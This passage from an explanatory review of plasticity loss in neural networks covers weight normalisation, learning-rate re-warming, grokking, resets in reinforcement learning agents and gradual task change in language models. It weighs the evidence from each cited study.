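Here $W_0$ is the initial matrix and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The rescaling leaves the network's output unchanged, and the effective learning rate then follows the schedule the engineer chose.

The normalisation also gives dead units a way to recover. It makes each unit's normalised pre-activation depend on all the others in its layer, so a little gradient reaches a dead unit through its active neighbours. Adam enlarges small gradients, which may be enough to bring the unit back.

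Lyle and colleagues tested the method by training a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, which they redrew 500 times. Without normalisation, the network's gradients grew to unstable sizes. With layer normalisation alone, the gradients shrank as the weights grew, and performance on later tasks fell. When the researchers also restored the weights to their initial length after every task, the network kept learning new tasks about as well as a randomly initialised one.

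In a second comparison, over 200 relabellings, they added Normalize-and-Project to networks that already used L2 Init, shrink and perturb, ReDo or another remedy. Almost all of the networks improved, except for the one with ReDo, and the differences between them became much smaller. This suggests that the other remedies had partly compensated for uncontrolled weights.

Lyle and colleagues say they focus on trainability, not generalisation. They did check test accuracy on fixed datasets, where the method made little difference (94.64% against 94.65% on CIFAR-10, and 77.26% against 77.08% on ImageNet). But the networks in these tests were not warm-started, so there was no resulting loss of generalisation for the method to repair.

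Even a steady effective learning rate doesn't prevent every loss of trainability. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* notes that fixing a matrix's length fixes only the average of its squared singular values, so some directions can still shrink towards zero while others grow. Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026), in *SingularClip*, isolated this effect by starting MNIST networks with a few large singular values per matrix and the rest close to zero, while keeping the length of every matrix the same. The fewer large values a network had, the more steps it needed to fit its training images. Their remedy periodically clips all the singular values to a fixed range.

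### Raising the rate to replace old features

Normalize-and-Project stops the effective learning rate from falling, but a warm-started network may need a higher rate to generalise well. In 2025, Lyle, Ghada Sokar, Razvan Pascanu and András György argued that fitting new data and replacing old features are different demands. A network can often fit new images by slightly adjusting features it already has. It generalises well only if it replaces the features that don't suit the new data, which may take larger steps.

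Lyle and colleagues therefore propose re-warming, or raising the effective learning rate to a high value and then lowering it again. They keep the projection from Normalize-and-Project because weight growth would otherwise cancel part of the increase. The high rate has to be temporary because large steps prevent the fine adjustments needed for good final accuracy.

An idealised calculation in their appendix shows how the effective rate could control feature change. They treat the gradient as random noise and ask how likely one step is to switch off a ReLU unit that is active for a given input:

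$$P = \frac12 - \frac1\pi\arctan\frac{\alpha^2}{\eta\sigma}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the length of the unit's incoming weights and $\sigma$ is the size of the gradient when that length is 1. With $\eta\sigma = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, about 3.2% of active units switch off in a step. Doubling $\alpha$ lowers this to about 0.8%. The calculation treats gradients as random noise, which real gradients aren't, so it describes how easily features change but not whether the changes are useful.

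The experiments used two measures of feature change. One compares which hidden units are active for which inputs at two points in training. The other compares how similar the network's internal representations of different inputs are to one another.

### Triggering grokking

The idea came from grokking, in which a network memorises its training data early, performs poorly on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly generalises. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in small transformers doing modular arithmetic. Many researchers explain the jump as the network slowly replacing features that only support memorisation with features that capture the rule. Lyle and colleagues conjecture that a warm-started network must go through the same process, but with features learned from earlier data to replace instead of random ones.

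Transformers with one attention block were trained to add two numbers modulo 117, so that 100 + 30 gives 13. The training set held 20% of the possible pairs. Almost all the networks fitted these pairs perfectly or nearly so, usually within a thousand steps, and training continued for a million.

Lyle and colleagues first left out layer normalisation and varied the learning rate and weight decay. Networks whose weights they regularly rescaled generalised quickly in every run, while networks with unconstrained weights needed strong weight decay to do so as consistently. They take this as evidence that the effective learning rate matters, rather than the size of the weights as such.

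They then tried to trigger grokking at a chosen time. They held the learning rate too low for grokking, in some runs for several hundred thousand steps, then raised it and gradually lowered it again. Raising it to 0.01 changed the activation patterns and led to generalisation, even this late, but raising it to 0.001 did neither. The networks had memorised their training pairs long before, so the training loss would not have shown that the lower rate was inadequate.

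A high effective learning rate lets features change, but the loss surface also has to lead training to a solution that generalises. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalisation, the networks with rescaled weights failed to generalise at all. The normalisation made the inputs to the attention block much larger than usual, so each attention head concentrated on very few positions and became hard to train. In an unconstrained network, training could correct this by shrinking the weights that compute attention, but the projection kept those weights from shrinking. Adding weight decay to the normalisation layers' scale parameters solved the problem.

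In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) dispute the earlier conclusion about the size of the weights. They trained a small network without normalisation on addition modulo 59, measured the length of its weights when it grokked on its own, then held the weights at a fixed multiple of that length. Raising the multiple from 0.85 to 1.30 increased the median time to grok from 1,492 to 27,925 steps, a factor of about 19. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened this time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the length.

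This is hard to explain if the effective rate is the main cause. Under an Adam-like optimiser, increasing the weight norm from 0.85 to 1.30 lowers $\eta/\lVert\theta\rVert$ by a factor of only 1.5, which should matter far less than an eightfold change in $\eta$. But without normalisation, a larger weight norm also produces larger outputs, so it has an effect separate from the effective rate. In a transformer with layer normalisation, Truong and colleagues found that holding the weights of one part of the network at a larger norm had a much weaker effect, delaying grokking by at most a factor of two.

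Both studies could therefore be right about normalised networks. The dispute concerns Lyle and colleagues' first experiment, which had no layer normalisation. In Truong and colleagues' study, the weights grew while the network was memorising, and rescaling would have prevented this growth. Some of the benefit that Lyle and colleagues attribute to a higher effective learning rate may have come from smaller weights.

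### Re-warming on CIFAR-10

Lyle and colleagues next ran an extended version of Ash and Adams's warm-start experiment. They trained networks for 70 epochs on 10%, 50% or 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and then for another 70 epochs on all of them. They used Adam and raised the learning rate again when the second stage began. They held the length of the weights roughly constant in one group and let it grow in the other.

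When the weights were constrained, final test accuracy did not depend on the size of the first subset. Accuracy was notably lower with unconstrained weights, even when the learning-rate cycle was repeated. The updates were about the same size in both groups, but in the second stage they changed the features less in the networks whose weights had grown, as the formula for the effective rate predicts.

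The baseline is the networks trained on all the images in both stages. They aren't fresh networks, since they trained for 140 epochs in total, but one would expect them to do at least as well as a fresh network trained for 70. Matching them is good evidence that no test deficit remained. The published curves show test accuracy, not training accuracy, so we can't tell from them whether there was ever a training deficit.

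A fixed schedule requires someone to know when new data will arrive. Lyle and colleagues therefore tried triggering the increase automatically with CUSUM, a 1954 method for detecting changes in a stream of measurements. CUSUM adds up deviations from the expected value and signals a change when the total is large enough. Applying it to the training loss closed the gap between the subsets as long as the weights were constrained by projection. Removing either projection or change detection reduced accuracy, and accuracy was lowest in networks that had neither and were trained with one long decay of the learning rate.

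The timing doesn't have to be exact. In another run they raised the rate five times at regular intervals, so that the new images arrived halfway through the third cycle. This also closed the gap, although the network needs at least one complete cycle after the data changes to get the full benefit.

Pawlak's learning-rate reset worked without projection, although weight decay may have had the same effect. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* instead scales the weights down towards their initial size, and also reports better generalisation.

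### Do both failures respond to the same rate?

Normalize-and-Project and re-warming both act on the effective learning rate. Keeping the rate from decaying protected trainability on random labels, and raising it restored test accuracy after a warm start. These results came from separate experiments, so they do not establish that the two failures are one problem. Nobody has yet taken a network with both deficits and measured how each responds as the rate rises.

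The learning rates needed also seem to differ. In some of the warm-start runs, Lyle and colleagues gave different layers different learning rates. Returning to the original rate did not always close the gap. Some of these settings required a rate above the highest one used in the first stage, and a tenfold increase left the smallest gaps. Berariu and colleagues had also needed a tenfold increase to shrink the deficit. A rate high enough to learn the first features may therefore be too low to replace them. The final layer's rate made no noticeable difference as long as the earlier layers kept theirs, which fits Ash and Adams's failure to repair a network through its last layer.

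Without normalisation, a higher learning rate can cause the loss of trainability. Nakatsuka and Kubo's unmodified network lost plasticity on Continual ImageNet at a learning rate of 0.001 but not at 0.0001, although its online accuracy averaged only 75.0% at the lower rate. Capping the weights did not prevent the loss at the higher rate. Advice to raise the rate therefore applies mainly to networks with normalisation layers and controlled weights.

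Dead units don't link the two failures either. Lyle and colleagues found that the layer-wise settings that produced more dead units overall also had larger warm-start deficits. But networks that started from smaller subsets didn't necessarily generalise much worse when they had more dead units than the others.

Re-warming may also leave damage that doesn't show up in average accuracy. Pawlak corrupted the images of only some classes during the first stage, then trained on clean images of every class. The network kept confusing the affected classes with the others, even when its overall accuracy was high. Pawlak reports that cycling the learning rate helped less here than when all the images were corrupted. High rates can also make training unstable, which is a greater danger for the Atari-playing agents on which Lyle and colleagues next tested re-warming.

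## Adaptation and transfer in reinforcement learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent learns by acting in an environment and collecting rewards. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and its return is the total reward it earns in an episode, such as one game. Many agents also train a value network, which predicts how much reward will follow from a given situation.

An agent's training data changes even if its environment never does. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list three reasons. First, an untrained agent wanders around near its starting position and reaches new situations only as its policy improves. Second, a better policy earns more reward, which changes the correct value of each situation. Third, the value network learns partly from its own predictions. If the agent receives reward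 $r$ and moves to situation $s'$, the training target for the previous situation is

$$r + \gamma V(s'),$$

where $V$ is the network's current prediction and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose the agent earns 1 at every step, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the network starts by predicting 0 everywhere. The first target is 1. Once the network has learned to predict 1, the target becomes 1.99, and it keeps rising toward 100 although nothing in the environment or the policy has changed.

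### Why return mixes the two failures

An experimenter can train an old image classifier and a fresh one on the same new images. A reinforcement learning agent, however, collects its own data, so a weak policy leads to worse data. An old agent may therefore fall behind a fresh one even if its network could learn equally well from the same experience. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., 2026) studies how loss of plasticity depends on exploration, meaning the spread of an agent's actions around its preferred one. The paper notes that the causes of the loss are still not clearly identified.

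Experimenters mostly report return in the environment where the agent trained. A low return there could mean lost trainability, poor generalisation or poor exploration. An agent may fit its recorded experience well and still get a low return because its predictions fail in the slightly different situations it meets next. Return is therefore not a training accuracy, but it isn't a test accuracy either, because the agent then trains on those situations too.

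Igl and colleagues used two methods to separate failures of trainability from failures of generalisation. They trained an agent on some levels of a game and tested it on others, and they used images to imitate an agent's changing data without running an agent.

### Passing changes that do lasting harm

For the image experiment, Igl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 epochs. They altered the data during the first 1,000 epochs and used the full, correct dataset for the rest. In one version, they started with a small part of the dataset and added more images after each epoch. In another, they started with all the labels wrong and gradually corrected them. The third was similar, except that they redrew the remaining wrong labels every epoch.

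| Data in the first 1,000 epochs | Training error | Test error | Test deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% | – |
| Redrawn wrong labels | 0.19% | 16.8% | 2.0 |
| Fixed wrong labels | 0.20% | 19.2% | 4.4 |
| Growing dataset | 0.18% | 23.4% | 8.6 |

This design shows a failure of generalisation, because the training errors differed by at most 0.03 points and the test deficits remained after 1,500 epochs on correct data. The baseline had seen the full dataset from the start, so it isn't strictly a fresh network, but it serves the same purpose.

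Igl and colleagues explain the harm with their legacy feature hypothesis, which holds that a network reuses old features if they are relevant to the new data, even when better ones exist. To test this, they trained networks on altered data with a fixed share of correct examples, then on the full dataset. Between the stages, they measured how useful the old features were by training only a new output layer on them. Features that supported about 30% accuracy did little harm to the final network, but features that supported about 60% markedly lowered its test accuracy. A network with nearly useless features apparently learns new ones. The result is also evidence against dead units as the main cause, since they should have hurt the networks with the least useful features too.

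The damage was in the networks' features, and their predictions on the training images were still good. Igl and colleagues trained a new network to copy those predictions without using the true labels, and it reached the test accuracy of a network trained on unaltered data.

Iterated Relearning (ITER) is a remedy for agents based on this idea. At intervals, a fresh network learns to imitate the agent's current policy and value predictions, then replaces the agent's network, so the agent keeps its behaviour but gets new features. ITER was added to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns from experience collected by the current policy instead of a large store of old experience.

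Igl and colleagues trained the agents on 500 levels from each of several games in ProcGen, a benchmark that generates levels at random, and tested them on new levels. In the game Climber, ITER raised test return without raising training return, so it improved generalisation. In BigFish it raised both, which could reflect better generalisation, better fitting or better data. The agents already used weight decay, so ordinary regularisation had not been enough.

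Some of ITER's benefit may be unrelated to changing data. Igl and colleagues cite earlier work in which copying a network into a fresh one of the same design improved test accuracy on a fixed dataset. ITER may therefore be partly a general regulariser, as shrink and perturb is for image classifiers.

### Primacy bias and resets

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) describe agents that overfit their first experiences and then fail to learn from later ones. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run using Soft Actor-Critic, an off-policy algorithm that keeps past experience in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly. One agent collected 100 steps of experience, made 100,000 updates on them, and then trained normally. It had not recovered after almost a million further steps.

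That experiment can't show whether the fault lies in the network or in the poor data that a badly trained robot collects. In a second experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step performed badly. Nikishin and colleagues gave its replay buffer to a fresh agent, which learned quickly, so the old data had been good enough and the first agent's networks had failed to use it. This is about as close as an ordinary reinforcement learning experiment comes to training a fresh network on the same data, although the new agent soon added better data of its own.

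The experiment doesn't show which of the two failures occurred. Nikishin and colleagues call it overfitting, which suggests poor generalisation, but they measured return and used no held-out environments. Some of their other results look more like lost trainability. In a task with rare rewards, one agent had reached the goal in about 2% of its recorded attempts, yet its value network had learned nothing from them. In another task, a value network's predictions grew far too large and stayed that way for hundreds of thousands of steps. An experimenter could test the two explanations by keeping part of a replay buffer out of training and comparing old and fresh networks' prediction errors on both parts.

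Nikishin and colleagues propose periodically resetting some or all of an agent's layers while keeping the replay buffer. They report interquartile means, which average the middle half of the scores so that a few extreme results don't dominate.

| Agent | Tasks | Reset | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | Last layer | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| Soft Actor-Critic | Simulated control | All layers | 501 | 656 |
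| DrQ | Simulated control from images | Last three of seven layers | 569 | 762 |

Resets helped more when agents made more updates per step. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled Soft Actor-Critic's score. This fits the overfitting account, because the agent trains more on each early experience, but extra updates also give the weights more time to grow and more units time to become inactive. Emptying the replay buffer at each reset badly hurt performance, so the method depends on relearning from stored experience. An on-policy agent has no replay buffer and must transfer its knowledge in another way, as ITER does.

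### Training return and test return under three kinds of change

Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, scored training and test return separately for PPO agents. (Jordan Ash had also run the original warm-start experiments.) Their main environment is a small maze in which the agent gains a point for each blue jewel it collects and loses one for each red jewel. Training lasted ten rounds with 100 mazes per round, and the data changed between rounds in one of three ways:

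- **Permute:** they shuffled the positions in the agent's view, using the same rearrangement throughout a round.
- **Window:** they replaced the old mazes with 100 new ones.
- **Expand:** they added 100 new mazes to the old ones, as in the warm-start experiments.

The baseline was an agent whose weights were completely reset before every round. Each return is the change from the same method's return at the end of the first round, and each method was run five times. The table gives the p-values for the permute condition. A p-value below 0.05 means that a difference this large from the reset agent would be unlikely to arise by chance.

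| Method | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start | Worse (0.04) | Worse (0.02) |
| CReLU | Worse (below 0.001) | Worse (below 0.001) |
| L2 penalty | No clear difference (0.94) | Worse (0.02) |
| Layer normalisation | No clear difference (0.45) | Worse (below 0.001) |
| Shrink and perturb | No clear difference (0.93) | No clear difference (0.39) |
| Regenerative regularisation | No clear difference (0.90) | No clear difference (0.99) |
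| Layer normalisation with soft shrink and perturb | No clear difference (0.84) | No clear difference (0.82) |

Soft shrink and perturb applies a tiny version of standard shrink and perturb after every update. It replaces each weight with $(1-\beta)$ times its current value plus $\beta$ times a new random starting value, where $\beta = 10^{-6}$.

The rows for layer normalisation and the L2 penalty show the same pattern as Network B in the invented example at the start, where training performance holds up but test performance falls. Layer normalisation did significantly worse on the test mazes than an untreated warm start. So an agent, like an image classifier, can stay trainable and still generalise worse, and restoring training return isn't always enough to restore generalisation. Regenerative regularisation did well in both training and testing, although it hardly helped warm-started image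 classifiers. This may be because the agents had also lost training performance, while the classifiers had not.

However, these scores measure change, and a method that does well from the first round has more to lose. Layer normalisation tends to improve agents in general, so an agent that used it could lose more test return than the reset agent and still finish with a higher return. Comparing the final returns directly would show whether there is a true test deficit.

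The evidence is also weaker outside the permute condition. Juliani and Ash describe a clear decline in the window condition, but in the maze their own statistical tests showed no significant difference between the warm-started and reset agents, either in training (p = 0.47) or on the test mazes (p = 0.40). In the expand condition, the warm-started agent did slightly better in training and slightly worse on test, as a warm-started classifier might, but neither difference was significant. In CoinRun, a ProcGen game, they report significant losses under all three kinds of change, and layer normalisation was among the three most effective remedies.

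In a regression on 27 results from the maze, larger weights predicted lower training return, and dead units predicted lower test return. The finding is tentative because there were so few results, but it suggests that training and test return may decline for different reasons. In warm-started classifiers, by contrast, other researchers found that dead units were absent or did not track test accuracy.

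### One agent, four bodies and three cycles

Lillo and Cheney tested whether the choice of activation function, which made such a difference on random labels, also matters for agents. They trained a single PPO agent to control four simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator, one after another, with a million steps on each, and went through the sequence three times. All four bodies shared two hidden layers of 256 units, but each had its own input and output layers, which were kept from one cycle to the next. The paper lists the sequence as HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, but reports results for HalfCheetah, Humanoid, Ant and Hopper.

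They tested two activation functions of their own. Smooth-Leaky is Leaky ReLU with the corner at zero rounded off:

$$f(x) = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)\,x\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{cx}{p}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the slope for strongly negative inputs, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped sigmoid function, and $c$ and $p$ set the width of the bend. Randomized Smooth-Leaky draws $\alpha$ at random from a fixed range during training and uses the middle of the range afterwards.

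Their plasticity score measures how well an agent performs late in training. They take each run's average return on a task over the last 15% of the final cycle and rescale it so that 0 is about the lowest return any of the activation functions produced on that task and 1 is about the highest. The score is the interquartile mean of these rescaled returns.

To measure transfer, they changed the friction in the simulator and recorded the agent's return there as well. The train-test gap on task $e$ in cycle $c$ is the training return minus this test return, and the reported figure is the change between the first and last cycles:

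$$\Delta\text{GAP}_e = \text{GAP}_{3,e} - \text{GAP}_{1,e}.$$

A positive value means the gap widened. The table covers the five activation functions with the best plasticity scores and gives 95% confidence intervals for each task. Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and PReLU is a Leaky ReLU with a learned slope.

| Activation | Plasticity score | Overall gap change | HalfCheetah | Humanoid | Ant | Hopper |
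|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized Smooth-Leaky | 0.39 | −59 | −49 ± 864 | 0 | −336 ± 972 | −69 ± 96 |
| Sigmoid | 0.33 | 86 | −289 ± 2,577 | 19 ± 111 | 276 ± 1,018 | 152 ± 129 |
| Smooth-Leaky | 0.33 | 36 | 847 ± 1,612 | 0 | 44 ± 1,089 | 27 ± 73 |
| Swish | 0.31 | 273 | 534 ± 1,314 | 0 | 781 ± 730 | 13 ± 37 |
| PReLU | 0.27 | 36 | 840 ± 596 | −316 ± 2,212 | 94 ± 660 | −22 ± 74 |

The paper's main table gives the overall change for Randomized Smooth-Leaky as 59, which would mean its gap widened more than that of Smooth-Leaky or PReLU. The missing minus sign must be a misprint, because the appendix gives −59 and the results for the separate tasks produce the same figure. The overall change is an interquartile mean, which for four tasks is the average of the middle two values, here −49 and −69.

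By the point estimates, Randomized Smooth-Leaky had the best plasticity score and a narrowing gap. Lillo and Cheney read this as a sign that it didn't gain trainability by overfitting, but the intervals don't support much confidence in that. For both of their functions, every interval measured on a working agent includes zero, so the gap may have widened, narrowed or stayed the same. The three clearest changes in the table are all widenings: Sigmoid on Hopper, Swish on Ant and PReLU on HalfCheetah.

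The overall figure also obscures differences between tasks. It averages raw returns, which run into the thousands on HalfCheetah but stay in the low hundreds on Hopper, so a change of 50 points is proportionally much larger on Hopper. It also leaves out the largest and smallest changes, so the average widening of 847 in Smooth-Leaky's gap on HalfCheetah has no effect on its overall figure of 36.

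The zeros for Humanoid come from a rule that Lillo and Cheney use, which assigns a gap of zero to any run with a return below −500. Most of the agents failed so badly on Humanoid that the simulation became unstable, and the average return with Randomized Smooth-Leaky was about −600,000. Subtracting one such number from another would produce a huge and meaningless gap. But the rule makes an agent that learned nothing appear to transfer perfectly, so the zeros should not count as evidence of good generalisation. Leaving Humanoid out would not change the direction of the result for either of their functions.

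A narrowing gap between training and test return can also be a bad sign in an agent that still works. If an agent becomes worse at its training task but keeps some general skill, its training return falls toward its test return or even below it. Lillo and Cheney acknowledge this. Deep Fourier features, which use sine and cosine waves as activation functions, narrowed the gap most, by 239, but had a plasticity score of only 0.18.

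Neither measure compares the agent with a fresh one. An activation function that works better from the first step would get a high plasticity score even if the agent lost some ability during training. An experimenter would have to train a fresh agent on each body for the same number of steps and test it under the same altered friction to find the two deficits.

The best slopes were also much smaller than on the supervised image tasks, where slopes of about 0.6 to 0.9 did best. For the PPO agent, Lillo and Cheney selected 0.1 for Smooth-Leaky and a range of 0.01 to 0.02 for the randomised version. Ordinary Leaky ReLU, with a slope of 0.8, scored 0.16, no better than ReLU. The steep negative slope that had kept networks trainable on random labels therefore does not explain the new functions' success here.

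### What higher Atari scores can show

Hare and Tortoise periodically resets a fast network (the Hare) to a slow average of its weights (the Tortoise). The method improved the test accuracy of warm-started image classifiers, and it has also been tested on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games that limits the agent to 100,000 steps of experience per game. Many Atari agents already keep a slow copy of their value network to provide steadier training targets. In the Atari test, this copy served as the Tortoise, and the main network was reset to it every 4,000 updates.

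The experiments used two agents, DrQ and BBF. DrQ has a small network and trains on randomly shifted images. BBF has a deeper network and already combines shrink and perturb with resets of its final layers. The scores are interquartile means over the games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1.

| Agent | Treatment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ | None | 0.243 |
| DrQ | Shrink and perturb | 0.139 |
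| DrQ | Hare and Tortoise | 0.287 |
| DrQ | Final layers reset every 40,000 steps | 0.288 |
| DrQ | Final layers reset every 40,000 steps, with Hare and Tortoise | 0.328 |
| DrQ | Final layers reset every 20,000 steps | 0.332 |
| BBF without its self-supervised objective | Its usual resets | 0.826 |
| BBF without its self-supervised objective | Its usual resets, with Hare and Tortoise | 0.891 |
| Full BBF | Its usual resets | 0.940 |

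The self-supervised objective is an extra training task that helps BBF learn how the game changes over time, but it about doubles the computation. Hare and Tortoise recovered more than half of the objective's benefit without the extra computation. Hare and Tortoise also helped DrQ, but frequent resets of the final layers, which hold most of that network's weights, helped more. Shrink and perturb, the best single repair for warm-started classifiers, made DrQ much worse.

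Hare and Tortoise may not work the same way in Atari agents as it does on images. At each update in the Atari agents, the slow network's weights become an average of 99.5% their old values and 0.5% the fast network's. After 4,000 updates, the slow network's original weights contribute $0.995^{4000}$, or about two billionths. The slow network mostly averages the last few hundred updates, so resetting to it cannot keep the agent close to where it was at the previous reset. In the image experiments, the earlier weights still contributed between 14% and 82% at the next reset. The benefit in Atari more likely comes from smoothing out recent changes.

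These scores do not show which failure the method repaired. The agents were trained and tested on the same games, so a higher return could mean that the network fitted its targets better, predicted more accurately in new situations, or chose actions that produced more useful data. The gains do show that the method helps the agent as a whole, which is enough if the only goal is to play those games well. They are not evidence that the agent would perform better on a new level or under altered rules.

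Lyle and colleagues also applied learning-rate re-warming to reinforcement learning, where both the inputs and the right answers keep changing, and they report that it improves generalisation there too. For warm-started image classifiers, the evidence was test accuracy on held-out images. A higher return in a game the agent trained on would be weaker evidence of generalisation, because re-warming is built on Normalize-and-Project, which protects trainability and could raise return by itself. Comparing agents with a steady and a re-warmed learning rate on held-out ProcGen levels, with Normalize-and-Project in both, would isolate the effect of the higher rate.

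## Language models and gradually changing data

Most experiments on lost trainability switch abruptly from one task to the next. Real-world data usually changes more gradually. The word "sick", for example, has come to mean "cool" in some contexts, but people still use it to mean "ill". In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Tianhui Liu and Lili Mou tested how much of the damage is caused by the abrupt switch. They measured trainability and generalisability separately, using image classifiers and a small language model.

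### A cipher that changes with every task

To test trainability, Liu and Mou used random labels on images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They also used a text version, in which a network memorises arbitrary pairs of random letter strings. Testing generalisability requires tasks with a rule that also holds for unseen examples. One of their two tasks shuffles the pixels of EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST that includes handwritten letters, and the other is a new task called the bigram cipher.

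Each cipher task gives every letter a secret number $\pi$. The network reads a string of letters $x$ and has to write a string $y$ in which

$$\pi(y_i) = \pi(x_i) + \pi(x_{i-1}) \pmod{|V|},$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the alphabet. Suppose "c" has the number 20 and "a" has 9. Where "a" follows "c", the sum is 29, which wraps round to 3 in a 26-letter alphabet, so the network must write the letter numbered 3. The next task assigns new numbers.

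Liu and Mou used only the first block of T5-small, a pretrained language model, because the full model would be too powerful for such simple tasks. They trained this network on 1,280 strings for 200 epochs per task and tested it on 512 others. The 26 letters form only 676 possible pairs, and the training strings contain each pair many times on average. The network can therefore decode new strings from a memorised table of pairs without learning the addition, which makes this a fairly easy kind of generalisation.

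### Blending one task into the next

Liu and Mou made the changes gradual in two ways. Interpolation blends each old example with its new version. For shuffled pixels, the blended image is

$$x^{(\alpha)} = (1-\alpha)\,x^{\text{old}} + \alpha\,x^{\text{new}},$$

and $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 in 50 steps. For random labels, they blended the labels instead. The old label fades until every class has the same probability, and then the new label fades in.

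Task sampling mixes the datasets without changing individual examples. At each step, a share $\alpha$ of the examples comes from the new task and the rest from the old one. This also works when an old example has no natural counterpart in the new task.

The study compared gradual change with four remedies applied to sudden change: an L2 penalty, shrink and perturb, ReDo (which resets inactive units) and spectral regularisation (which limits how far each weight matrix stretches its inputs). The text tasks use BLEU-2, which measures how many of the output's tokens and pairs of neighbouring tokens match the correct answer.

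| Task | Score | Untreated network, sudden change | Remedies that worked | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, MNIST | Training accuracy | From 100% to chance after 50 tasks | ReDo, in part | Slight loss after task 35 |
| Random labels, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet | Training accuracy | Fell | L2; ReDo, in part | Largely preserved |
| Random text pairs | Training BLEU-2 | Fell | Spectral, shrink and perturb | Largely preserved |
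| Shuffled EMNIST | Test accuracy | Fell by about 10% over 100 tasks | All four | Largely preserved |
| Bigram cipher | Test BLEU-2 | Fell to 20% after 50 tasks | Spectral, shrink and perturb | Largely preserved |

Changing the data in smaller steps worked better. On the cipher, a sudden switch caused the score to drop sharply after 12 tasks. Adding a single halfway stage helped somewhat, and using 50 steps kept the score nearly perfect throughout.

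The cipher result is hard to classify because no task in the table has both a training score and a test score. Liu and Mou treat it as a loss of generalisability, but a network that could no longer fit the training strings would also fail on the test strings, and the same one-block T5 did lose training performance on the random text pairs. The same two remedies worked on both text tasks, and the same two failed. The simplest explanation is that the network lost trainability in both cases, although a training score on the cipher could prove this wrong.

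### Why gradual change might help

Liu and Mou give a theoretical explanation. If the loss surface changes only slightly, the lowest point of the network's current valley moves slightly too, and gradient descent can follow it. Over many such changes, the task can become very different without the network leaving the valley. They prove this for changes that amount to a small, invertible transformation of the weights.

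Their own blends don't always meet that condition. If two pixels swap places, both equal their average at the halfway point, and an invertible transformation can't merge two pixels into one. With random labels, every image has the same label at that point. The theorem also covers only the training loss, so it guarantees nothing about unseen examples.

The halfway point may itself be a remedy. A network trained to give every class the same probability loses its confidence in its old answers, and according to Nakatsuka and Kubo, that confidence pushes pre-activations down when the labels change. Task sampling has no such stage. Lyle and colleagues' experiment had none either, but they saw almost no harm when they redrew 1% of the labels at a time, so suddenness probably does matter in itself.

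### Why it did not rescue warm-started classifiers

Berariu and colleagues had tried something close to task sampling in 2021. They drew a growing share of training examples from all of CIFAR-10 and the rest from its first half, but the deficit in test performance remained.

One difference is that Liu and Mou's tasks contradict each other. An answer that was right on the old task is usually wrong on the new one, so a sudden switch causes large errors and disruptive updates. A gradual switch spreads these out. In Berariu and colleagues' experiment, the old images kept their labels, so there was little disruption for a gradual change to reduce. The harm seems to have come from what the network learned while it had too few images.

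The baselines differ too. Berariu and colleagues compared their network with a fresh one. Liu and Mou looked for a decline over a sequence of tasks, and compared gradual change with sudden change. Their comparison would not have revealed whether gradually trained networks were a steady few points worse than fresh ones from the second task onward. Igl and colleagues' image experiment suggests that such a deficit is possible, because gradually correcting wrong labels left a test deficit, though that kind of change does involve contradictions.

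The two results are therefore compatible. Gradual change can prevent a collapse over many conflicting tasks, but it has not removed the smaller test deficit left by a limited first dataset. To test whether a deficit also remains after gradual change in the cipher tasks, one could train a fresh T5 block on each task and compare its accuracy on training and test strings with that of the block trained on the whole sequence.

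### Eight languages in rotation

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for plasticity loss in models trained on natural text. They trained eight GPT-style models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters outside the embedding table (which stores a vector for each token). Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order. They repeated this cycle up to 48 times, each time drawing a new sample from a pool of 100 billion tokens per language.

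At the end of each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, a language outside the sequence. They scored the copy by the area under its loss curve on held-out Vietnamese text, so a lower score means faster learning, and then discarded it.

Earlier training helped the larger models at first. The score of the 314-million-parameter model improved by more than 1.5% before it began to worsen. Smaller models reached this turning point sooner. The two smallest worsened straight after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a power law to the turning points:

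$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the score starts to worsen. Doubling the size of a model multiplies $T$ by about 1.8. For a billion parameters, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens.

They conclude that increasing model size delays the loss, with diminishing returns, but can't prevent it. The evidence for diminishing returns is thin, because the fit uses only eight models and the exponent has a standard error of 0.10. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.58 to 1.08, which includes an exponent of 1, at which doubling model size would double the delay. The evidence that a turning point exists is stronger, since all eight models reached one.

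The turning point marks when further pretraining starts to slow the model's learning of Vietnamese, not when the model falls behind a fresh one. The effects are also small, and for the three smallest models, the choice of pretraining language alone changed the Vietnamese score by about 2%. The main experiment avoids this variation by always testing after Russian.

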